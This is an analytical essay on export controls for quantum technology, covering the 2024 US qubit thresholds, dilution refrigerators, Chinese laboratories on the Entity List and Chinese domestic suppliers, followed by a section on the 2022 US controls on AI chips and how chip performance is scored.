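The entry for quantum computers, 4A906, uses two measurements, the number of physical qubits and the average error of a C-NOT gate between neighboring qubits. A computer needs a license if its qubit count falls in one of the tiers below and its error is no higher than that tier's figure in the second column. The third column, which is not part of the rule, gives a rough estimate of how many physical qubits of that quality are needed to make one logical qubit that fails about once in 10,000 rounds of error correction.

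| Physical qubits | Highest error covered | Physical qubits for one such logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | 17 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | 161 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | 241 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | 449 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | 721 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | 1,457 |
| 2,000 or more | No limit | |

It may seem odd that the rule accepts worse qubits as machines get larger. BIS explained that a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The surface code, a common method of error correction, shows why. A logical qubit of size *k* (2, 3, 4 and so on) takes 2(2*k* − 1)² − 1 physical qubits. If each physical gate fails with probability *p*, the logical qubit fails in each round with a probability of roughly

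0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)ᵏ.

When *p* is 0.1 percent, each increase in *k* makes failures ten times rarer, so a small code is enough. When *p* is 0.5 percent, each increase only halves the failure rate, so the code has to be much larger. At 1 percent, adding more qubits doesn't help. BIS also put the highest tolerable error at about 1 percent, and said that machines reach this level at around 2,000 qubits.

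BIS did not publish a formula, but the estimates in the third column follow its tiers fairly closely, except for the last. A 2,000-qubit computer needs a license even if its gates fail 5 percent of the time, a rate too high for it to correct its errors.

The steps between tiers also produce odd results. Quantinuum, an American-British company, launched a trapped-ion computer called Helios in November 2025 with 98 qubits and, by the company's figures, a two-qubit error of about 0.08 percent. On those figures Helios is not controlled, because a machine with fewer than 100 qubits is controlled only if its error is 0.01 percent or lower. It would need a license if it had two more qubits of the same quality.

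The entry includes several definitions so that companies can't argue over what to count. A qubit counts only if it works to specification and the operator can calibrate, initialize, control and read it. The qubits must also be "connected", meaning the computer can perform a two-qubit operation on any pair, directly or indirectly. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which solve optimization problems by letting a system settle toward its lowest-energy state. Some annealers have thousands of qubits, but they cannot run the standard algorithm for factoring.

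### What a 34-qubit computer can do

An ordinary computer can do anything that a 34-qubit quantum computer can. To simulate one exactly, it has to store 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, numbers. At 16 bytes each, they need about 275 gigabytes, which a single large server can hold in memory. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 40 qubits take about 18 terabytes and 50 take about 18,000 terabytes. No computer could store the numbers for 100 qubits. A machine in the higher tiers may therefore be impossible to simulate this way and still not be useful.

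Breaking codes takes far more qubits, though estimates have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to under a million in May 2025. In February 2026 the startup Iceberg Quantum published a design that needs fewer than 100,000. The next month, researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic calculated that about 10,000 qubits made from single atoms could run the factoring algorithm at code-breaking scale, though such a small machine would be very slow. That is still about 300 times the 34-qubit threshold.

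BIS justified the 34-qubit threshold as a sign of "a high level of technological sophistication" that called for national security controls. It did not name any military task that a 34-qubit computer could perform. It explained that qubit count reflects the advances in design and manufacturing that will let engineers build very large systems, and that the error rate reflects qubit quality. BIS set the threshold partly for computers that did not exist yet, since it expected "a near-term generation" of machines to reach it.

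The 10-microgal threshold for gravimeters is close to the signal from a tunnel that an army might want to find. The 34-qubit threshold for quantum computers instead marks the point at which a rival could learn from a machine how to build a better one, and is not tied to a particular military use. The rule therefore sets a performance threshold but works as a technology-wide control, because it restricts progress toward every use of quantum computers, civilian and military.

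There is a reasonable argument for setting the threshold so low. If officials waited until a machine could break RSA-2048, China might already have bought all the smaller machines it needed to learn from. But the same argument could justify almost any threshold, since buyers can learn something from every early machine. Tying the threshold to code-breaking would at least give officials a reason to raise or lower it in line with estimates of the machine size needed to break codes. A threshold based on sophistication would have to rise as foreign machines improve, as with sensors.

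### Refrigerators, chips and purified silicon

The same entry, 4A906, covers qubit chips and the electronics that control and measure qubits, if a company specially designed them for a computer above the threshold. New entries cover inputs further up the supply chain, and most of these have their own thresholds:

| Item | Covered if it |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration system | can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours |
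| Two-stage pulse tube cooler | can stay below 4 kelvin and remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin or below |
| CMOS chip, the ordinary type of computer chip | can, by design, work at 4.5 kelvin or below |
| Parametric amplifier | works below 1 kelvin at frequencies from 2 to 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels |
| Wafer prober, which tests chips before a factory cuts them apart | works at 4.5 kelvin or below on wafers at least 100 millimeters wide |
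| Silicon and germanium | has less than 0.08% of certain unwanted isotopes |

A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. Superconducting qubits typically work at 0.02 kelvin or below, because heat destroys their quantum states. Heat is hard to remove at such temperatures, even at a rate of 600 microwatts, which is much less than a small indicator light gives off. A refrigerator with more cooling power can hold more qubits and their wiring.

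BIS set the refrigerator threshold based on the systems on the market. Laboratories tend to use the weakest systems for basic research and the strongest to develop larger quantum computers, though BIS admitted that this distinction "is not clear-cut". A physicist who needs a powerful refrigerator for an experiment unrelated to computing must therefore get the same license as a company building a quantum computer.

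The chips and amplifiers solve problems that arise as quantum computers get larger. Most quantum computers have control electronics outside the refrigerator, connected to the qubits by cables. As the number of qubits grows, the cables take up too much room and slow down the signals. Engineers want to move the electronics inside, but ordinary chips stop working reliably at about −40 °C (233 kelvin), which is why the controls cover chips made for 4.5 kelvin. The amplifiers pick up the very faint signals that reveal whether a qubit is 0 or 1. Cold wafer probers let developers test many qubits quickly without cooling each chip separately.

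Purified silicon matters for qubits that store information in the spin of an electron, a tiny magnetic property. Nearly 5 percent of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus is also magnetic and disturbs the electron. The rule covers silicon with less than 0.08 percent of isotopes with magnetic nuclei, whether as a gas, a solid or a thin layer on a wafer. The limit is easy to enforce because sellers already ship purified silicon with a certificate of its composition.

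Related entries cover software and know-how. Entry 4E906 covers know-how for developing and producing qubit chips and control components, but not complete computers. A company may therefore share a general plan of its machine more freely than the design of the chip inside.

These inputs are mainly useful for superconducting and silicon qubits. None of the entries in the table covers the lasers that trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines need, although the entry for computers applies to all designs and covers some ion-trap chips. The rule therefore does not resolve Howell's objection about components. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, made the same point three months after the rule, saying that controls are harder to design when nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will succeed. If the Caltech and Oratomic calculation is right, the smallest code-breaking machine might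 use neutral atoms as qubits, and a ban on powerful refrigerators would do little to stop it.

### Licenses and the exception for allies

Exporting the quantum items to any country requires a license unless an exception applies. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for a group of friendly countries and deny those for China, Russia and other countries of concern. For all other countries, officials decide case by case whether an export would add to the military potential of a country of concern or destabilize a region.

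The rule makes no exception for civilian users, so a Chinese hospital faces the same presumption of denial as a Chinese weapons laboratory. Controls are less strict inside the United States, where a general license allows American employers to share controlled quantum know-how with staff from China if they report it each year.

The main exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), removes the license requirement for exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item. BIS keeps a table of qualifying countries and items. The countries include Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*. If a country controls quantum computers but not enriched silicon, American companies can ship quantum computers there without a license but still need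 one for enriched silicon.

The exception gives allies a reason to copy the American list, because their companies and laboratories can then buy American equipment more easily. It also addresses Howell's worry that foreign companies would fill the orders Americans had to refuse, but only for companies in countries that copy the list. BIS gave exporters until November 5, 2024, to comply with the quantum controls on shipments to friendly countries.

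### Allied controls outside Wassenaar

Governments normally agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia blocked updates there after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its partners therefore wrote similar controls into their own laws. BIS said the United States would still propose the items to Wassenaar, as the 2018 Act requires.

Russia is only one cause of delay. According to SIPRI, adding items to the lists can take a long time even without a veto, and proposals to replace the regimes have gained little support. *The future of export controls on quantum technologies*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, treats the stalemate as one of several pressures on Europe, along with China's rapid technological progress and America's unilateral controls since 2018. The deadlock was only partial. The EU's September 2026 update, which drew partly on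 Wassenaar's 2025 decisions, added equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times.

Britain introduced its own quantum controls in 2024, and Japan adopted similar ones around the same time, concentrating on quantum computers, circuits that operate at very low temperatures and other enabling technology. The EU had more trouble because its common list traditionally followed decisions by the international regimes. Six member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national controls instead. The Quantum Insider reports that in late 2025 the European Commission replaced many of these with an EU-wide "500-series" of controls that do not depend on Wassenaar, and that Britain then aligned its rules with the new series.

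An American control on refrigerators for quantum computers would have achieved little without Britain, Finland and Germany. Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain lead the small group of companies that make large refrigerators for quantum computing. When Britain refused a license for Oxford Instruments equipment, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors, because Finland's controls were not yet fully in force. The Chinese company Origin Quantum used German equipment to build its computer, according to MERICS.

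Common rules have not ended the complaints. In October 2026, *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the European quantum industry group QuIC wanted faster licensing and had asked the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a general authorization that lets companies export most listed items to a few close partners without individual licenses. Ivezic noted that QuIC had no data on how long licenses take. The request is plausible for small companies with few customers, but without that data it is hard to tell how much the controls burden them.

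### Anticipatory containment

Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies call the Western approach "anticipatory containment". According to The Quantum Insider's summary of their 2026 analysis, governments are trying to slow rivals before quantum technology becomes a large commercial industry, while keeping enough scientific cooperation to make progress themselves. Export controls usually begin with finished products and later spread to the equipment and materials used to make them, but for quantum computing, governments restricted exports across nearly the whole supply chain at once.

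The September 2024 rule fits this description well. BIS wrote it for a coming generation of machines, chose a threshold far below any known military use, and included inputs as far up the supply chain as silicon gas. The general license for foreign staff and the exception for allies match the second half of the thesis. But "containment" suggests a tighter barrier than the rule creates. Chinese buyers can still import computers below the thresholds, weaker refrigerators and many lasers, as long as no other control applies.

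Cho and Shagina expect the controls to work best where only a few allied companies make an item, as with large refrigerators. They expect controls on lasers, optical parts and much control electronics, which more companies make, to add cost and delay but not to deny China the technology. They also point out gaps, since Russia and China can produce some silicon-28, the form of silicon that spin qubits need, and older rules unevenly cover helium-3, a rare gas used in the refrigerators. China also has its own controls on technology for cooling below 6 kelvin, and Chinese companies have begun to make the refrigerators themselves.

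*Strategic governance of quantum supply chains* (Cho, Kop and Lee, 2026) describes the supply chains as narrow, fragile and spread across the world. A narrow supply chain is easy to block but also easy to damage. If Bluefors lost too many customers, American laboratories would suffer too. Cho and Shagina therefore think governments must support the companies at these narrow points as well as restrict their sales. In May 2026 the US government proposed to invest $2 billion in nine quantum companies, mostly to expand chip production.

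Other scholars doubt that policy can rely on such chokepoints. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su of the University of Macau argue that the industry is too young to have established supply chains and chokepoints, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*. They nevertheless think that the security exceptions in world trade law allow countries to control quantum technology because of its possible future military uses. Such controls could therefore be legal but ineffective. Two weeks before the September rule, Huber (2024), in *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here*, judged American restrictions on Chinese quantum organizations "neither effective nor desirable."

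These disagreements are partly about facts that will become clearer as the technology matures. The refrigerator controls depend on allied companies remaining the main suppliers and on superconducting or silicon qubits remaining important. If either condition fails, the controls will mostly burden the sellers.

In *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, Nguyen (2025), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, questions the reasons for the rules. Nguyen argues that some thresholds, such as 2,000 qubits, describe machines that nobody can yet build, so the controls mainly regulate knowledge. The title also suggests that when a government restricts a technology as dangerous, it signals to investors that the technology is powerful, whether or not anyone has shown this.

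The criticism is strongest for the top tier, where a company has no finished machine to export but may have designs, software and skilled staff. It is weaker for the lower tiers, since Helios came within two qubits of needing a license about a year after the rule took effect. It doesn't apply to refrigerators and amplifiers, which laboratories already buy. A control on knowledge can still serve a purpose, because know-how is much of what a rival would gain from an early machine. But it is harder to justify such a control by what a finished computer will do, because nobody has one to test.

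President Trump's executive order of June 22, 2026, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, keeps the emphasis on inputs. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to work with allies to keep "critical quantum-enabling technologies" from countries of concern, partly by harmonizing export controls. The same section directs them to secure American quantum companies' access to foreign markets. Officials must keep security controls "robust and balanced" without unduly affecting American innovation. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United States Administration Issues New Executive Order on Quantum Innovation*, reads these provisions as a sign that export controls may change. Gorman and Pugh (2026), in *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology*, want the United States, Japan and Europe to align their policies on innovation and economic security.

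The order leaves the thresholds unchanged, but it could supply evidence that BIS lacked in 2024. It gives the Energy Department 180 days to set up a national center for measuring the performance of quantum computers. It also requires intelligence and defense officials to assess how larger commercial machines affect national security, including the replacement of today's encryption, and to report within a year and annually after that. With those findings, BIS could tie its thresholds to particular military uses. The report on coordination with allies is due sooner, on December 19, 2026.

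## Chinese quantum laboratories after they were cut off

On May 9, 2024, BIS added 22 Chinese quantum organizations to the Entity List, including the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, one of the country's leading centers for quantum research. An American company now needs a license to sell them anything under the Commerce Department's authority, even an ordinary voltmeter, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule issued that September instead restricted certain quantum items, regardless of the buyer.

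### From military projects to quantum research

In November 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the first Chinese quantum organizations to its Entity List: a national laboratory in Hefei, the quantum communications company QuantumCTek and its Shanghai affiliate. BIS's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021) states that they had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of military applications". The US Commerce Department's *Commerce Lists Entities Involved in the Support of PRC Military Quantum Computing* (2021) identifies those applications as countering stealth and submarines, breaking encryption, and developing unbreakable encryption.

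In 2021 officials had tied each organization they listed to military work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) instead lists the 22 organizations for seeking American goods for "advancing China's quantum technology capabilities", on the grounds that this threatens US security because quantum technology has military applications. That reasoning would apply to any capable quantum laboratory in China.

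Some of the 22 have obvious military connections. Seven carry the name of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state defense contractor. BIS also accused USTC and one CETC company of advancing China's nuclear program, and accused three other listed organizations of involvement in shipping controlled goods to Russia. But many of the rest publish openly in international journals, as Huber points out, and USTC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics teach and study far more than quantum technology. "Almost all of China's core strength in quantum information research has been listed," the physicist Yin Zhangqi told the *South China Morning Post* (Peng, in *China’s quantum tech ‘core strength’ targeted by latest US trade blacklist*).

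The new reason also makes it harder to get off the list. A laboratory listed for a military project can at least end the project, but one listed for advancing quantum technology would have to give up its field. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" to list anyone, but BIS published only its conclusions, so outsiders cannot check the case against any particular laboratory.

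Both rounds covered every item, so the practical effect on a listed laboratory was the same. But the reason given in 2021 could extend only to organizations that supported military work, while the reason given in 2024 could extend to those working on the technology for any purpose, as a technology-wide control does. In March 2025, according to PostQuantum's *China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, BIS also listed companies that supply the laboratories, including two refrigerator firms, Scikro and Physike.

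### What a dilution refrigerator does

The effect of these measures is easiest to follow in dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits to about 20 millikelvin (mK).

It works by mixing two forms of helium. Below about 0.9 kelvin, a mixture of helium-3 and helium-4 can separate into two liquids, with almost pure helium-3 floating on helium-4 that has a little helium-3 dissolved in it. A helium-3 atom absorbs heat when it crosses from the upper liquid into the lower one, much as water absorbs heat when it evaporates. Pumps draw helium-3 out of the lower liquid, more atoms cross to replace it, and the machine sends the gas around again. In an ideal machine, the heat removed each second is

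*Q* = 84 *n T*²,

where *Q* is in watts, *n* is the number of moles of helium-3 that circulate per second, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. More cooling therefore takes more helium-3 and bigger pumps. The formula also shows how quickly cooling power falls with temperature. A refrigerator that removes 450 microwatts (µW) at 0.1 kelvin can remove at most 18 at 0.02 kelvin, where the qubits operate. This small figure matters because every cable to a qubit brings in some heat.

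Physicists have known how to build these refrigerators for decades, but making a reliable product is harder. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built one that reached 34 mK in the late 1970s but later dropped the research, according to Asia Times. Finnish, British and American companies together held about 70 percent of the world market, MERICS reports, and for several years there were rumors that Washington would use the refrigerators as a chokepoint. By January 2020, there were public reports that the United States planned to propose controls on them to the other Wassenaar members (Law360, 2020).

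### Refused in Britain, bought from Finland

Britain acted before the United States. The trade secretary, Trevelyan (2021), confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the government had refused Oxford Instruments several licenses for exports to China in 2020. The reasons were the risk of diversion to weapons of mass destruction or the risk to British security, and the details were classified. Britain still issued 947 licenses for dual-use exports to China that year, worth £1.6 billion.

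According to a specialist newsletter cited by MERICS, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences bought three refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland for 18 million yuan in 2022, after a British refusal. Trevelyan's letter names neither the customers nor the equipment, so it does not confirm that the academy was one of the buyers refused. If the newsletter's account is right, the refusal lost a British company the order and delayed the academy. At about 6 million yuan each, the Finnish machines were probably not ruinously expensive. Fudan University's procurement notice, *复旦大学稀释制冷机采购中标公告* (2021), records a 4.9-million-yuan contract awarded to Oxford Instruments for a single refrigerator in December 2021. The notice also suggests that British bids in China had not stopped, although it does not show that Fudan received the machine.

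The American listings alone could not have closed this gap. BIS listed the Beijing academy two years after the purchase, and US rules cover foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when the goods contain enough controlled American parts. Finland still had not completed its own control list in December 2024, though MERICS found no evidence that the sales had continued into that year.

### Chinese refrigerators

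By then Chinese laboratories could buy dilution refrigerators from domestic suppliers. QuantumCTek and a research center in Hefei began delivering the EZ-Q Fridge in the second quarter of 2023, according to Global Times' *China makes breakthrough on dilution refrigerator for quantum computing chips* (2024), and announced mass production in February 2024. CGTN (2023) reported that Origin Quantum had built a machine on its own production line by October 2023. In June 2024, a month after BIS listed the company, it released a larger model, the SL1000 (CGTN's *China makes breakthrough in quantum computing dilution refrigerator* (2024)). That same month the startup Hefei Zhileng delivered a machine that set what its backers called a record, according to China Daily's *GUi-backed company sets new record with dilution refrigerator* (2024).

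The Institute of Physics moved more slowly. It built a prototype refrigerator and promised that the next generation would match imported machines "in terms of usability and stability", according to Inside Quantum Technology's *China Scientists Develop Prototype Fridge Able to Reach Quantum Computing Temperatures*. *Development of 400-μW cryogen-free dilution refrigerators for quantum experiments* (Guan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) described a later prototype that ran below 10 mK for more than 100 hours. CASQI, a company that grew out of the institute, published results for a much more powerful system in December 2025.

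| Refrigerator | Date | Lowest temperature | Heat removed at 0.1 kelvin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Instruments Proteox5mK | October 2020 | below 5 mK | over 850 µW | Asia Times |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | not given | not given | over 1,000 µW | PostQuantum |
| EZ-Q Fridge | 2023 | about 10 mK | 450 µW | PostQuantum |
| Origin Quantum, first model | October 2023 | 12 mK | not given | CGTN |
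| Origin Quantum SL1000 | June 2024 | not given | 1,000 µW | PostQuantum |
| Hefei Zhileng ZL-DR400 | June 2024 | 7.45 mK | not given | China Daily |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences prototype | July 2024 | 7.6 mK | 450 µW | Guan and colleagues |
| CASQI | December 2025 | 6.6 mK | 2,000 µW | PostQuantum |

On these two measures, the best Chinese machines have come close to Western ones or passed them. But the CASQI system combines four dilution units, so it can't be compared directly with a standard model. The EZ-Q Fridge falls below the 600-microwatt threshold in the 2024 rule, so it competes with refrigerators that unlisted Chinese laboratories may still be able to import. The SL1000 was the first machine in the table to replace one that Western governments restrict.

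The figures come from the manufacturers and are incomplete. PostQuantum notes that no Chinese manufacturer has published data on vibration, which disturbs qubits, and that many of the temperatures are for an empty refrigerator, without the hundreds of cables that a working computer needs. Western machines have run for a decade or more, compared with two or three years for the Chinese ones, and Western companies are still developing new designs. In April 2025 Oxford Instruments (2025) announced that it had installed the first two refrigerators of a larger, modular design for customers who had outgrown existing ones. Quantum Design has since bought the division that makes them, paying £60 million, about the division's annual revenue (Magnetics Magazine's *Quantum Design Acquires Oxford NanoScience Joining Two Leading Cryogenic Companies*).

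Chinese refrigerators also depend on foreign suppliers. They need a pulse tube cooler to reach about 4 kelvin before the helium mixture can cool them further, and PostQuantum reports that an American subsidiary of Bluefors and Japan's Sumitomo dominate the market for these coolers. The helium-3 in the mixture comes from Russia and the United States as a byproduct of nuclear weapons, according to MERICS. A government that wanted to stop Chinese production might have more success restricting these inputs than the finished refrigerator.

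### Huber's case against broad controls

Huber, a quantum researcher then studying at Peking University, argued in August 2024 that broad controls would probably not preserve an American lead for more than a decade.

Quantum technology is young, so export controls may target an approach that is later abandoned. Governments that had restricted vacuum tubes when they still competed with transistors would have wasted their effort. A young technology is also easier to copy, because the leaders have had little time to build up experience that others lack. A researcher in China told Huber that most quantum components, unlike the most advanced chipmaking machines, need only "a couple of smart PhDs and a few years" to replace.

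Huber also points out that the field is international. About half of the papers from American institutions have foreign co-authors, and the leading makers of lasers, refrigerators and amplifiers are in Europe. Finally, the American lead is limited, as Chinese researchers compete well in many quantum technologies and are ahead in quantum communications.

The second reason has been weaker since 2024, because European countries and Japan now control many of the same items. The third depends on the field. China's lead in quantum communications does not help it build a quantum computer, and MERICS found the United States still ahead in quantum computing research. The figure of a decade is a judgment rather than a calculated result.

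Huber describes a Chinese company in Hefei that switched to making amplifiers and gave research groups discounted samples. The groups could not get foreign amplifiers, so they were glad to use an untested product and tell the company what was wrong with it. Huber's 2025 guest commentary for RUSI, *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, explains that Chinese suppliers had struggled to persuade laboratories to risk an expensive experiment on an unknown brand. Export controls removed the established brands, which gave laboratories every reason to help the local supplier succeed. Local companies could also repair equipment on the spot, while a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States.

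The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence consists mostly of conversations and companies' own claims. Both accounts are also by the same person. Origin Quantum, for example, claims that 80 percent of its computer is Chinese. PostQuantum, which broadly agrees with Huber, suspects that the other 20 percent includes pulse tube coolers and helium-3, which the refrigerator needs to run.

### The value of a delay

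Huber accepts that the controls slow Chinese work for a time. A decade's delay is a poor result if the aim is a permanent lead, but it may be enough if the controls are only meant to hold back that work until RSA is replaced.

A laboratory that finds a substitute for an imported part may still be worse off. If a substitute amplifier adds too much noise, a graduate student may spend months looking for the fault in the qubits. Replacing imports can also be costly, as Huber concedes. These problems would slow progress in the number and quality of the laboratories' qubits, but an announcement that a Chinese company has matched a foreign specification does not reveal them.

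But waiting a year for a refrigerator may not delay a code-breaking computer, and it causes a full year's delay only if the refrigerator was what held the group back. The hardest remaining problem is error correction, and a group can use the wait to work on designs, software or a type of qubit that needs less cooling.

### Did the controls create the Chinese suppliers?

The US controls cannot have prompted Chinese companies to start making refrigerators, because they were already delivering them in 2023, and the United States listed the 22 organizations and set its refrigerator threshold in 2024. Origin Quantum also could not have designed the SL1000 in the month after its listing.

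The earlier measures are harder to dismiss. According to The Quantum Insider's summary of the analysis by Cho and Shagina, factory production began within two years of the first controls. That timing fits the 2021 listing of QuantumCTek, and the British refusals came even earlier. But Hefei's local government had already announced a 10-billion-yuan quantum fund in 2017, as Huber reports in a later article. Chen Jie, who runs a cryogenics company in Nanjing, recalled that its state-owned parent approved a project on refrigeration for quantum computing in 2018. According to PostQuantum, Chen called the Entity List an "Honor Roll" and said that it had brought a flood of orders, but PostQuantum dates the interview to June 2023, eleven months before BIS listed the company.

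Even the 2018 project does not settle the question, because Washington began to signal controls on quantum technology that same year. Chinese planners may have acted because they wanted self-reliance in general, because they feared losing their suppliers, or both.

Purchase records could help separate these causes. Chinese public institutions publish notices, like Fudan's, that give the brand, model and price of what they buy. If listed laboratories switched to Chinese refrigerators after May 2024 while similar unlisted laboratories kept buying from Bluefors, the listings probably caused the switch. If both groups switched at the same rate, better Chinese products or government pressure to buy local would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because, as Huber notes, unlisted organizations also prepare for restrictions.

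Another test compares parts that Western governments restrict with parts they mostly leave alone. In late 2024, MERICS found that Chinese announcements concentrated on refrigerators, microwave connectors and thermometers for superconducting computers. It saw no similar push in the specialized lasers and photon detectors used in optical computers, which Western controls had not covered. This supports Huber, although Chinese planners and Western officials may have identified the same bottlenecks. More recent evidence points the other way. RUSI reports that the Chinese company Precilaser has sold nearly a hundred laser sets to Harvard University, and PostQuantum reports that a Chinese photon detector entered mass production in October 2025. Controls on refrigerators cannot explain Precilaser's sales to Harvard, though the listings also cut some Chinese laboratories off from American lasers.

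This evidence suggests that government money and early warnings created most of the suppliers, and that the refusals then brought them customers. Huber's RUSI commentary similarly traces the supply base to state support and American signals years before the main controls. It is still unknown how many years the refusals saved the Chinese suppliers.

### China's own controls

China also restricts exports of some of its own quantum technology. MERICS reports that in 2020 China added quantum encryption to its catalog of restricted technologies, so exporters need government approval. The main method, quantum key distribution, sends an encryption key as single particles of light. An eavesdropper cannot measure the particles without disturbing them, which alerts the users. China has the world's largest quantum key distribution network, with 12,000 kilometers of links and two satellites, so the control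 protects a technology in which it leads.

The catalog also restricts technology for cooling below 6 kelvin, a field in which China has been catching up. The limit applies regardless of cooling power or purpose. Read literally, it could cover the cooling of magnets in hospital scanners, which operate at about 4 kelvin, so it is broader than the American threshold for refrigerators.

Huber expects China's quantum controls to stay fairly narrow, because Chinese companies want to sell abroad and the government wants them to shape international standards. China's controls on raw materials have been less restrained. PostQuantum reports that China restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and five more in October, including ytterbium, which some trapped-ion computers use as qubits. China then suspended the October controls for a year after a summit with the United States. Further controls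 could affect American laboratories, which rely on foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, for critical inputs including precision lasers and cryogenic equipment, according to CNAS (2026).

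## AI chips, 2022 to 2024: how speed limits became a broad denial

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a rule that required a license to export the fastest AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial. The chip limits took effect two weeks later. Over the next two years, BIS tightened them, added controls on a type of memory, and restricted more chipmaking equipment. Unlike the quantum computers covered by the September 2024 rule, which hardly anyone could use yet, AI chips were already in mass production, and most of their buyers were civilian.

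### One chip, many uses

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. To train a model, engineers run examples through it and adjust the parameters slightly each time. Nearly all of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of these steps at once.

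An AI chip does the same arithmetic whether the model translates contracts, forecasts the weather or picks missile targets. Even a finished model can serve both civilian and military users. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the example of a model for detecting illegal fishing vessels that could equally well identify military ones.

Data recorded by AI chips can show that someone is training a model, but not what the model is for. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the period, has counters for operations, memory access and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Software that analyzes this kind of data has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cloud data centers whose operators cooperated. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

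A magnetometer's good performance on a moving platform suggests naval use, but an AI chip's speed doesn't indicate whether its use will be military. Officials who wanted to keep these chips from the Chinese military could either rely on what buyers told them or refuse all of them.

### Why officials controlled the chip itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the official reasons for the controls. The bureau stated that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also stated that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI to track its own citizens.

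Officials first tried to restrict specific buyers. In 2015 they put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it had used American processors to build two supercomputers, which they believed served nuclear weapons work. They listed more Chinese computing organizations in 2019 and 2021. The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 listed organizations but also covered every other buyer in China. BIS explained that many existing controls apply only when the seller knows about a forbidden use, and that military-civil fusion makes such uses harder to recognize.

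One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly contain older chips made in China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that this was true of some weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons depend on advanced chips. This is a good reason to keep the chips from weapons designers, but it doesn't show that many of the chips would otherwise have gone to them.

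BIS's control on the fastest chips has a performance threshold but is technology-wide in effect, because a Chinese weather service that wants H100s faces the same presumption of denial as a missile laboratory. BIS called its controls "focused", which is true in that they cover only a few kinds of items, and said they did not impair civilian trade. It also described the rule as consistent with the policy of keeping the largest possible lead, which Sullivan had set out in a speech three weeks earlier. The rule was lenient on deemed exports, which its new license requirement for China did not cover, so American companies could still share know-how about these chips with Chinese engineers on their own staff.

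### The 2022 test: speed and connections

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it reached both of these limits:

- a processing score of 4,800, which combines speed with the length of the numbers the chip handles;
- a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, not counting most working memory.

In 2023 BIS simplified the score and named it total processing performance (TPP):

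TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length corrects for this. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 at both lengths.

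The rule uses a chip's speed on "dense" calculations, not the doubled figure that data sheets often also list for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros. The H100's dense speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The A100 exceeds the limit by only 4 percent, and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits are close to the A100's specifications, and neither corresponds to a particular military task.

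The connection test matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. By controlling only chips with both high speed and fast links, BIS could restrict those suited to large clusters without restricting fast gaming chips that connect poorly.

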